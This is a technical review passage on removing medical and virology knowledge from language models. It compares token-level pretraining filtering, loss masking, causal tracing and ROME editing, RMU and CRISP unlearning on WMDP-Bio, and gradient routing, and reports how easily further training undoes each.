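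Real documents are mixed in much the same way. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, 37% are more than one-tenth medical, and the remaining 40% contain some medical tokens but at most one-tenth. The 23% is probably too low, since one token wrongly labeled medical is enough to take a document out of that group. Only half the tokens in the documents their document classifier flagged were medical, so removing those documents whole would discard about as much other text as medical text.

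### How each token gets its label

Labeling millions of tokens by hand would take much longer than labeling documents, so Rathi and Radford derived the labels from the internal activity of another language model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which become active on one recognizable kind of text. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted poorly, the researchers had 600 medical ones.

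A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The filter requires two because the broader features also respond to ordinary biochemistry. The program then also labels as medical any token next to a medical one if any of the 600 features is active on it at all, and repeats this step until it finds no more tokens to label. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" therefore gets the label, not only "catheter". Rathi and Radford chose these thresholds mostly by looking at the results, and they admit that the labels contain errors.

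Running a model of that size over a whole corpus would take too much computation, so they used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on those. The classifier has to consider the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" at the start of a sentence may refer to medicine or to computer security, and often only the later words show which. It combines two small language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards, and uses a weighted sum of their internal numbers to classify each token.

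The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages it had not seen in training. ModernBERT-Large, the larger model O'Brien and colleagues had used for documents, reached 0.812 on the same task. Both scores measure agreement with the sparse autoencoder's labels, which only approximately identify medical content.

### Hiding a token or taking it out

Once the classifier has flagged a token, there are two ways to keep the model from learning it. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but drops it from the training objective:

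loss = −Σ mᵢ · ln p(tokenᵢ, given the tokens before it)

Here mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other token. The model still processes the flagged token when predicting later tokens. Removal also sets mᵢ to 0, but replaces the flagged token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never processes the original.

The difference could be large for definitional facts. If the classifier flags only "virus" in the sentence "A virus multiplies only inside living cells", masking doesn't train the model to produce that word, but it does train the model to predict "multiplies only inside living cells" after it, which is the fact the developer wanted to remove. Under removal, the model learns that something unnamed multiplies only inside living cells. If the classifier flags the whole sentence, neither method trains the model to predict it, although under masking the sentence can still help the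 model predict what follows.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used masking because it still lets a model acquire knowledge. They trained a model on short texts about invented authors, whom it could not have learned about elsewhere, and masked only the authors' names. The model then produced a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training on the same texts. Yet it answered 20.8% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% before any training. These results show that masking a name does little to stop a model from learning facts about whatever it names.

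### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models spanning two orders of magnitude in size, the largest with 1.8 billion weights. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Those trained with token filtering did worse on some medical tests than the model trained with document filtering, and about equally well on the subjects they were supposed to keep. Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

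The gap was wider on open-ended health questions. With another language model as the judge, token filtering cut the share of correct answers by a factor of up to 20. Answers were also up to three times less likely to be relevant or coherent. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model compared symptoms, while all three filtered models took "cold" to mean a low temperature. The model trained with masking still stated that "Covid is a virus, whereas a cold is a disease", which is garbled but keeps part of a definition. Masking may have let this through, or the model may have learned it from pandemic news, since the filter's definition of medicine excluded public health. A single answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

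The best-known result is that token filtering made the largest model 7,000 times less efficient at learning medicine. To get this figure, the researchers trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss on medical text against compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. They then looked up how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss:

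slowdown = compute of the filtered model ÷ compute of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss

The filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. If developers increase the training text in proportion to model size, as they often do, compute grows with the square of the size. The equivalent unfiltered model would then be about 84 times smaller, with roughly 22 million weights. On other subjects, the filtered model still performs like a model of its actual size.

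The 7,000-fold slowdown is a ratio of compute, so it does not mean that the model knows one seven-thousandth as many medical facts as it otherwise would. Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. For example, if loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented value), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss about 56% higher. The figure also covers medicine as a whole. A model could have a high average loss on medical papers because it cannot predict their vocabulary, and still be able to explain in plain words what a virus is.

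The slowdown grew with model size, because extra compute reduced medical loss more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones. In a separate series of models with up to 521 million weights, starting the filter after 40% of training made it about ten times less effective by the same measure.

*DETER* provides a partial check by another group, which trained models of up to 1.03 billion weights with both kinds of filter and measured their loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In the largest models, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 on medicine and 0.44 on biology, and token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering did far more damage to medicine, but with both filters the loss rose about three times as much on medicine as on biology. The two filters' ratios were also close to each other at the three smaller model sizes.

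This does not refute Rathi and Radford's claim that token filtering gives a better trade-off, because the two filters in *DETER* differed in strength. A document filter strict enough to reduce medical knowledge as much as the token filter did might have removed much more knowledge of biology. But virology borders most closely on biology, where the advantage of token filtering is less clear than it is for physics or history.

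### Further training compared with unlearning

Like O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford found that filtering withstands further training better than unlearning does. They tested the unlearning method that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much training text as the unlearned model to reach the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The model with masking needed 3 times as much, and the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much.

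*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* says both studies show that filtering takes orders of magnitude more compute to undo. That is an overstatement for Rathi and Radford's models, where the difference is about one order of magnitude at best. In *DETER*, token filtering in the largest model took only about 1.5 times as long to undo as unlearning, although the unlearned model had already gone through document filtering before the unlearning.

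### Can an ignorant model decline a question?

A model with no knowledge of a subject may be unable to recognize questions about it, and so unable to decline them. *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a blog post on training anti-racist language models, made an early case for this view by comparing the model to a child. It argued that parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, rather than avoid the subject. The post also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because better models would infer the missing content from what remained.

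Research on toxic language provides some evidence for the worry. Wang and colleagues found that training a model on toxic text with the toxic parts masked made it better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Training only on the harmless sentences from the same source did not help.

Rathi and Radford tested the worry for medicine. They fitted a simple classifier to each trained model's internal activity and checked whether it could separate medical from non-medical tokens. The classifier did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They also trained their largest models to refuse health questions but answer general requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests.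 The model with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did badly, since that model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford explain this by proposing that refusing medical questions is easier than it looks. A model can do it without understanding medicine if medical words are unfamiliar to it. Toxic text lacks this signal because it consists mostly of words the model has seen in harmless sentences.

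If they are right, the model should have trouble with distinctions inside the removed subject, and it does. In small models trained with token filtering, a simple classifier was substantially worse at telling papers on infectious disease from papers on neurology than in the unfiltered model. This is a serious limit for virology, because a developer who removed the whole subject could probably train the model to decline virology questions in general, but would have more trouble training it to decline the dangerous ones and refer a question about a child's vaccination to a doctor. The prediction that better models will fill the gaps by themselves also remains open, because 1.8 billion weights is very small by current standards.

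### When the labels are wrong

Token labels are harder to get right than document labels, and critics of filtering often point to bad labels. Rathi and Radford measured the damage by flipping some of their classifier's decisions at random and training models on the results. The classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder on 11% of tokens. If a is its accuracy and r the share of decisions flipped, then

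error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

At an accuracy of *a* = 0.89, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Filtering was very sensitive to labeling errors, and a small increase in errors did more harm when the labels were still fairly good than when they were already poor.

A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that it removes nearly all the medical tokens and many harmless ones. In models of up to 521 million weights, this worked better as the models grew, presumably because larger models can learn other subjects from less text. Performance on those subjects still fell somewhat at every size.

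A token classifier can also be trained on labels for whole sentences or documents. When a language model assigned these labels and each token took the label of the text around it, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse as a filter than one trained on token-level labels, though the gap grew in larger models. Coarse labels are useful for virology, where a sparse autoencoder may not have enough features to separate the sensitive parts from the rest.

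Token labels, like document labels, record content and not influence, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier may miss some influential tokens for this reason. The influence estimates in *Bergson* covered only text that was already mostly on the subject. Nobody has used such estimates to search a whole corpus for the tokens that teach a model what a virus is. Some of those tokens may be in sentences about parasites, cells or reproduction, which a virology filter should keep.

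## Looking for biology knowledge in an ordinarily trained model

A developer whose model has already trained on the whole corpus has to look for virology knowledge in the weights. The main methods for finding knowledge in weights come from research on simple facts about places and people. Researchers later suppressed biology knowledge in ordinarily trained models by changing their inner workings, but their successes may not show where that knowledge was.

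### Tracing one fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which parts of a model matter when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same sentence:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and a program records the vector at every token and every layer.
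2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" usually becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the program puts back the vector from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information that the model needed.

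The result for each vector is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = p(answer, with noise and one restored vector) − p(answer, with noise)

Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.01, and restoring one vector raises it to 0.31. That vector's indirect effect is then 0.30.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for 1.6.

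Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the sentence. If virology works the same way, these MLP layers add information about viruses at the word "virus" in "A virus multiplies only inside living", and attention later copies it to "living", where the model predicts "cells". They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

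To test the idea, they edited facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a lookup table, in which a vector k stands for the subject and a vector v for what the layer adds in response. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a new vector v* and changes the matrix as little as possible so that

W₂ · k = v*

After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the right one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits carried over to reworded questions best when made at about layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of the tracing result.

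*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar structure in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. It finds the effect concentrated in early-to-middle MLP layers, again at the last token of the subject.

### Tracing does not show where to edit

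Tracing and editing agreed when results were averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether they also agreed for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J knew. ROME and a related method normally edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in the usual layers still worked.

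Hase and colleagues scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are not conclusive, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Tracing therefore had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, and across all of these the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, while tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One task was to erase a fact by making its true answer less likely, which is close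 to what unlearning attempts, and tracing was no real help in choosing which layer to edit for that either.

Hase and colleagues tentatively suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so a strong enough change in one can override the contributions of others. Causal tracing finds where information is present while the model processes a sentence, which may not be the best place to intervene. Hase and colleagues do not dismiss tracing as a guide to where information is present.

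More recent work mostly supports them. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three wordings, and the peak fell at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. For other facts, the peak also moved between layers, though usually within one region of the model. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the success of unlearning did not causally depend on changing the weights that localization methods had selected. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) is consistent with these results. There is good evidence that middle MLP layers matter on average, but little reason to think that each fact is stored in one place.

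Definitional facts about viruses may be even harder to locate. Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. A model can likewise get from "virus" to "needs a host cell", or from a description of something that needs a host cell to "virus", and an edit to one route may well leave the other intact. The analogy is limited, since the experiments used short prompts about named subjects, and a general statement about viruses could behave differently.

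### How RMU lowers WMDP-Bio scores

The unlearning method of Li and colleagues aims at a whole subject. It is called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning, and it disrupts the vectors that a model computes when it processes text on that subject. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues applied it at layer 7. They kept an unchanged copy of the model for comparison and drew one random direction u, a vector of length 1, which stayed the same throughout. Training then repeated three steps:

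1. The model processes a passage from the forget set, and the program measures how far its layer-7 vectors are from a fixed target, c·u:
   forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²
2. The model and its unchanged copy both process a passage from the retain set, and the program measures how far apart their layer-7 vectors are:
   retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²
3. The program adjusts the MLP weights in layers 5, 6 and 7 to lower the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

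For Zephyr-7B, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200. If a token's vector had only two numbers, (1, 2), and the target were (3.9, 5.2), the forget loss would be 2.9² + 3.2², or 18.65. Training would lower the loss by pushing the vector towards the target. RMU uses the same target for every token in the forget set, whether the passage describes a gene, an assay or the history of a vaccine, and it never specifies a fact to remove.

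The later layers have never received vectors like these, and they process them badly. An earlier version of the method steered the vectors towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that the benefit came from making the vectors longer, so RMU uses a random direction. In Yi-34B, the vectors for the forget set lengthened sharply after about 200 updates, while those for general biology papers stayed close to their original length.

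The method lowered WMDP-Bio scores in all three models that Li and colleagues tried. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 |

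Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving its WMDP-Bio score between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowering its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. RMU was also selective by subject, since Zephyr-7B's score on the chemistry part of WMDP, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8%. But scores on introductory virology fell in all three models, in two of them to about the level of guessing.

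### Why the layer RMU changes need not hold the knowledge

Every layer of Zephyr-7B after the seventh has exactly the weights it had before, so any virology facts stored in those layers are still there. The model fails to use them because those layers now receive unusable input. Its failure therefore does not show that the knowledge was stored in layers 5 to 7.

Li and colleagues' choice of layer is also weak evidence of where the knowledge is stored. They tried layers from the third to the last and chose early ones that worked well (layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral, layer 15 for Yi). They were looking for a good layer at which to disrupt the model, and Hase and colleagues showed, for single facts, that a good layer to intervene on need not be the one where tracing finds the information.

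The low scores suggest that RMU interfered with how the models processed the questions. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored about 40% on the full WMDP-Bio, probably with the help of clues in the answer options, while the models treated with RMU scored between 31% and 34%. The models differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one that merely lacked the knowledge should still have been able to use the same clues.

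Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the right answers from the vectors at each layer. It did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge superficially. But a probe has access only to the vectors that the model computes. If the input to a later layer is scrambled, a fact stored in that layer's weights may never show up in those vectors, so the probe result is compatible with the knowledge still being intact in the weights.

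Knowledge suppressed after training often returns with further training. When it returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the weights must still have held it.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

RMU disrupts the entire vector, including any parts unrelated to virology. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress only the parts related to the unwanted subject. They used sparse autoencoders to find these parts, the same kind of tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens.

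A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the vectors from one layer of a finished model. It first turns a vector h into a much longer list of numbers, a, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

a = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · a + b_dec

Each number in a is the activity of one feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Training minimizes

‖ĥ − h‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activities)

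The first term rewards an accurate copy of the vector. The second penalizes activity, so the network learns to describe each vector with only a few features. A token in a report on a school vaccination campaign might activate one feature for vaccines, one for schools and one for official announcements. Single neurons are rarely this specific. Training doesn't specify which features to find, so people or programs label them afterwards based on the text that activates them, and the labels can be wrong.

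CRISP compares the activity of each feature on two sets of 5,000 biology abstracts, one on expert-level virology and the other on general biology. It first picks the features that are active on many more tokens in the virology set. Of these, it keeps the ones with a high enough ratio:

ratio = total activity on virology text ÷ total activity on general biology text

A feature's total activity on virology must be at least 3 times its total activity on general biology. A feature with totals of 9,000 and 1,500 has a ratio of 6 and passes, while a feature for ordinary sentence structure would have a ratio near 1 and be excluded.

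CRISP then adjusts the model to lower the chosen features on virology text while keeping the vectors for general biology, and for 20 short explanations of harmless topics such as how vaccines work, close to the originals. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, the features came from six layers between the 4th and the 14th. The adjustments were to weights in layers 3 to 9, so a feature visible at layer 14 could disappear without any change to that layer's weights.

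### What the biosecurity features respond to

Ashuach and colleagues list the ten most prominent virology features at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public tool for exploring features. Five labels fit the subject well. Two of these concern infections, and the other three concern vaccines, health crises and the COVID-19 pandemic. The remaining five labels concern economic inequality, flowers and their seasons, financial crises, ongoing commitments, and technical codes.

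Ashuach and colleagues examined two of the oddly labelled features more closely. The flower feature also became active on text about how viruses replicate, and the financial-crisis feature on text about poisonings and terrorist attacks. They suggest that either the features mix several ideas or the labels describe them badly. They do not discuss the other three odd features. They describe the features as coherent overall, which seems generous when half the labels on the list have no clear link to disease.

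The mixing may depend on the model or its autoencoder. All the labels in the corresponding list for layer 24 of the larger Llama-3.1-8B concern infection, disease or immunity. Even these features, and those selected at other layers of Gemma-2-2B, cover material needed in medicine. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, they include features for nucleic acids and for the immune response. CRISP can tolerate some of this overlap because it suppresses the features only on virology text, while training the model to process general biology as before.

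### What CRISP removed and what it kept

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and another method. They tried 200 settings of each and used separate questions for the final test. They used high-school and college questions to measure how much biology the models retained. Another language model graded, from 0 to 2, how fluently the models continued 100 openings on biological topics.

| Model | WMDP-Bio (%) | General biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency |
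|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

CRISP removed about 85% of Gemma-2-2B's and Llama-3.1-8B's advantage over guessing on WMDP-Bio. Their general biology scores fell by less than one point and less than three points respectively, whereas RMU lowered them by more than six and more than nine. CRISP was therefore more precise, but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote noticeably worse about biology afterwards.

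The questions on general biology leave out MMLU's virology section, where RMU had done the most harm, so the study does not establish whether CRISP spares introductory virology. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells". After RMU, it produced a broken string of repeated words. After CRISP, it wrote that the virus uses the cells to produce its proteins. A single answer is weak evidence, and the opening already stated most of the definition, but the elementary account seems to have survived the suppression of the expert text.

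Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed information may persist in the model, and they report no relearning test.

### Detecting a topic and storing a fact

A feature for infection indicates that a text is about infection. It would probably be equally active on the true statement "Viruses multiply only inside living cells" and the false statement "Viruses multiply in clean water". A model has learned the fact only if its weights make "living cells" a more likely continuation than "clean water". The model also recomputes feature activity for each text, while its weights stay the same.

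The weights that detect a topic and the weights that store a fact about it can connect to the same neuron. In a simplified picture of an MLP layer, a neuron that responds to "virus" has incoming weights that detect the topic and outgoing weights that hold part of the fact by making "cells" more likely later in the sentence. If unlearning lowers the neuron's activity from 1 to 0, it stops contributing to the prediction, even though its outgoing weights have not changed. The model may still make the prediction if neurons that respond to "parasite" or "host" also support it. Such support is likely for a definitional fact that appeared in many contexts during training.

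An experiment to locate a fact therefore has to test that fact against others on the same topic. Meng and colleagues did something like this when they checked whether an edit had spread to similar subjects. WMDP-Bio scores average over a whole field, so the RMU and CRISP results are better evidence that a model's activity differs between virology and other text than evidence that any particular layer stores its virology knowledge.

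How well a model separates subjects also affects how well unlearning works. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, using the same data and the same three unlearning methods throughout. With each method, for the same amount of forgetting, models whose knowledge was more separated by subject lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

Researchers cannot directly check whether they have found the weights that hold particular knowledge in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* points out that comparing two localization methods shows only whether they agree, and they could both be wrong. It avoids this problem by choosing which weights will hold certain knowledge before the model is trained on the data, so researchers know the correct location in advance.

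## Twenty virology words routed to chosen neurons

A developer who chooses before training which neurons will hold virology knowledge does not have to search for it afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiment of this kind on virology in *Gradient Routing*. They chose 640 of a model's neurons and 20 common tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". Whenever the next token in the training text was one of the 20, the chosen neurons learned from it as usual, while masks held back learning in the other neurons in the same layers. Cloud and colleagues then deleted the 640 neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting virology papers.

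### Controlling where the gradient goes

A training program computes gradients backwards, from the loss to the first layer, in a procedure known as backpropagation. Let v be any number inside the model, such as a neuron's output, and let u stand for each later number that depends directly on v. The gradient at v is the sum of what arrives through all of them:

gradient at v = Σ (gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

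The last factor is the rate at which u changes when v changes. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a mask value α, which the researcher chooses according to the text:

routed gradient at v = Σ α × (routed gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

If α is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. A value of 0 blocks the gradient, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative value reverses it, so the weights that compute v move in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

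A model computes a score for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the next token is "virus" and the model gives it a probability p of 0.2, the gradient at its score is p − 1, or −0.8. Two neurons, A and B, each feed into that score through an outgoing weight of 0.5. In ordinary training, both receive a gradient of −0.8 × 0.5, or −0.4, and both become slightly better at predicting "virus". With a mask of 1 for A and 0 for B, A still receives −0.4 and B receives nothing. If the next token is "recipe", both masks are 1 and both neurons are updated.

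The masks leave the model's predictions alone. In the sample code that Cloud and colleagues published, a masked neuron with output a passes on

α·a + (1 − α)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum is always a, so every neuron still contributes to predicting every token. Unlike the loss masking that Rathi and Radford tested, routing also lets the model learn to predict the flagged tokens, mainly in a place that the developer can later delete.

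### Twenty tokens and 640 neurons

Cloud and colleagues trained the virology model, a 20-layer Transformer with 0.7 billion weights, on about 13 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They added roughly half of the WMDP-Bio forget set to the training data to make sure it included virology, and held out other papers in the set for testing.

The chosen neurons were numbers 0 to 79 in each of the first eight MLP layers. Each layer represents a token as 1,536 numbers, so in a standard MLP layer each neuron has 1,536 incoming and 1,536 outgoing weights. The 640 neurons would account for about two million weights, or 0.3% of the model. Cloud and colleagues chose MLP neurons partly because Meng and colleagues had found evidence that MLP layers hold facts. They had also tried attention heads, but deleting these damaged the rest of the model's performance too much.

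For the other neurons in those eight layers, the mask on the twenty tokens was −0.00000005, effectively zero. A small penalty on neuron activity encouraged the model to use few neurons at a time.

Besides words about viruses and infection, the word list includes "cell", "gene", "DNA", "bacteria" and "tumor", which are at least as common in general biology. But it leaves out most of a virology text's content. In the sentence "A virus multiplies only inside living cells", only "virus" is on the list, which has "cell" but not "cells". Routing therefore changes which neurons learn to predict "virus" after "A", but every neuron can learn to predict "cells" after "living", which is closer to the fact itself.

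The masks also leave out the attention weights and the twelve later layers, which learned from the twenty tokens in the usual way. Even in the first eight layers, a mask on a neuron's output blocks changes to its incoming weights but, by the formula above, not to its outgoing ones. The training therefore favoured the chosen neurons, but the rest of the network could still learn virology.

### Deleting the neurons

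Cloud and colleagues report the loss after deletion, the loss after some retraining, and how much higher each is than the original loss. Subtracting either increase from the corresponding loss gives the same original values, which are listed below.

| Test text | Original loss | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
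| The same without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deletion alone hurt the model more on general text than on virology papers, so the 640 neurons evidently also processed much that was unrelated to viruses. This is to be expected, because only the twenty tokens had special masks. On all other text the chosen neurons learned along with the rest, and later layers came to rely on their output.

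The difference appeared only after two stages of retraining. The model first trained for 32 steps on general web text, about 4.2 million tokens, with the deleted neurons kept inactive. It then trained for 20 steps on two papers from the forget set, and Cloud and colleagues recorded the lowest loss it reached on other papers from the set. By then the model had recovered 98% of the performance it lost through deletion on general text and 89% on virology papers.

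The remaining rises are easier to judge as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It rose 20% on virology papers, from 13.4 to 16.1, and 3% on general text, from 18.6 to 19.2.

Even with the twenty words excluded, the loss on the papers rose by 0.171, or 19% in perplexity (second row of the table), so the model becoming worse at producing those words was not the main cause of the increase. If the twenty words made up 3% of the tokens (an invented share), the loss on them would have risen by about 0.54, three times as much as on the rest, but the other tokens would still account for nine-tenths of the total rise.

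### A fairer retraining test

A reader commenting on the researchers' forum post, also called *Gradient Routing*, pointed out that the retraining used many different examples of general text but only two examples of virology text, shown ten times over. Virology might therefore have recovered more slowly because its retraining material was poorer, not because of where the knowledge had been.

The researchers accepted the criticism and reran the test, retraining on the original training mixture, which included some of the virology papers. They did this twelve times with different data. Loss on general text returned almost to its original level, but loss on virology papers stayed about 0.1 above where it started, which is a rise of about 11% in perplexity. A little over half of the effect found in the first test remained in this fairer one.

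Even this result lacks a control. If Cloud and colleagues had deleted 640 neurons from a model of the same size trained without routing, the loss on specialist papers might also have recovered more slowly than the loss on general text, because the papers are harder or rarer in the mixture. They ran such a control only on a much smaller model trained on children's stories, where deletion without routing had almost no effect. They also did not train a model of the larger size on text with virology filtered out, which would have shown how high the virology loss is when a model has never seen the subject.

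A rise of 0.1 or 0.18 is small, although an average can hide larger changes on a few important tokens. Cloud and colleagues measured only loss, at one model size. They did not test the model on the WMDP-Bio questions or general biology, or check whether it could still define a virus. Their result is evidence that training can make some neurons matter more for virology than for other text, but it does not show which virology knowledge the model lost.

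### Why unlabelled text might follow

The effect on tokens outside the list needs an explanation, because during training those tokens could change neurons anywhere in the model. Cloud and colleagues propose one that they call absorption:

1. Routing a limited set of text to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider subject.
2. Because all neurons take part in every prediction, these features also help the model predict related text that nobody has routed.
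3. The model's errors on that text are then smaller, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

The third step follows because the gradient, p − 1, shrinks towards zero as the prediction improves. Suppose the model gives "cells" a probability of 0.2 without the chosen neurons and 0.9 with them. The gradient that trains other neurons to predict "cells" then shrinks from −0.8 to −0.1, so they learn the connection about eight times more slowly.

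If absorption is strong enough, the chosen neurons could learn a definitional fact even though most of its words are not on the list. But the definition of a virus appears early in training and in many different contexts, so other neurons may learn it before the chosen ones predict it well. Absorption also doesn't separate the knowledge the developer wants to remove from other knowledge of the same subject, so strong absorption could put the basic definition and much of cell biology in the chosen neurons along with specialist virology.

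Cloud and colleagues saw a similar spread in a simpler experiment with a 303-million-weight model. They routed one token, "California", to one of the numbers in the vectors that pass between layers. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida". When they changed the number while the model was writing, four of the five published samples mentioned California. The researchers had no direct control over how far the association spread.

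### Evidence from children's stories

The main evidence for absorption comes from a small model with 28 million weights, trained on 400,000 simple stories written by a language model. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or a woodland, about 20% of the total. Cloud and colleagues used a procedure with three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: they added 64 new neurons to each of the first five MLP layers.
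2. Route: they trained the whole model from scratch, masking the original neurons in those layers on selected tokens in the forget stories.
3. Ablate: they deleted the new neurons and trained the model very briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

Each token's mask depended on how typical the token was of the forget stories. "Tree" occurred only in those stories, so its mask in the original neurons was −0.75, which trained those neurons to predict it badly. Words that were equally common in all stories had masks close to 1, and the mask for "bird" was in between.

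To imitate imperfect labelling, Cloud and colleagues then hid the labels of some tree stories at random and treated those stories as ordinary. With half the labels missing, about 40,000 of the 80,000 tree stories remain in the filtered corpus, and a filtered model can learn about trees from them. The routed model also trains on these stories without masks, but if absorption works, it uses the new neurons to predict them. Deleting those neurons then removes much of what the model would otherwise have stored in its other neurons.

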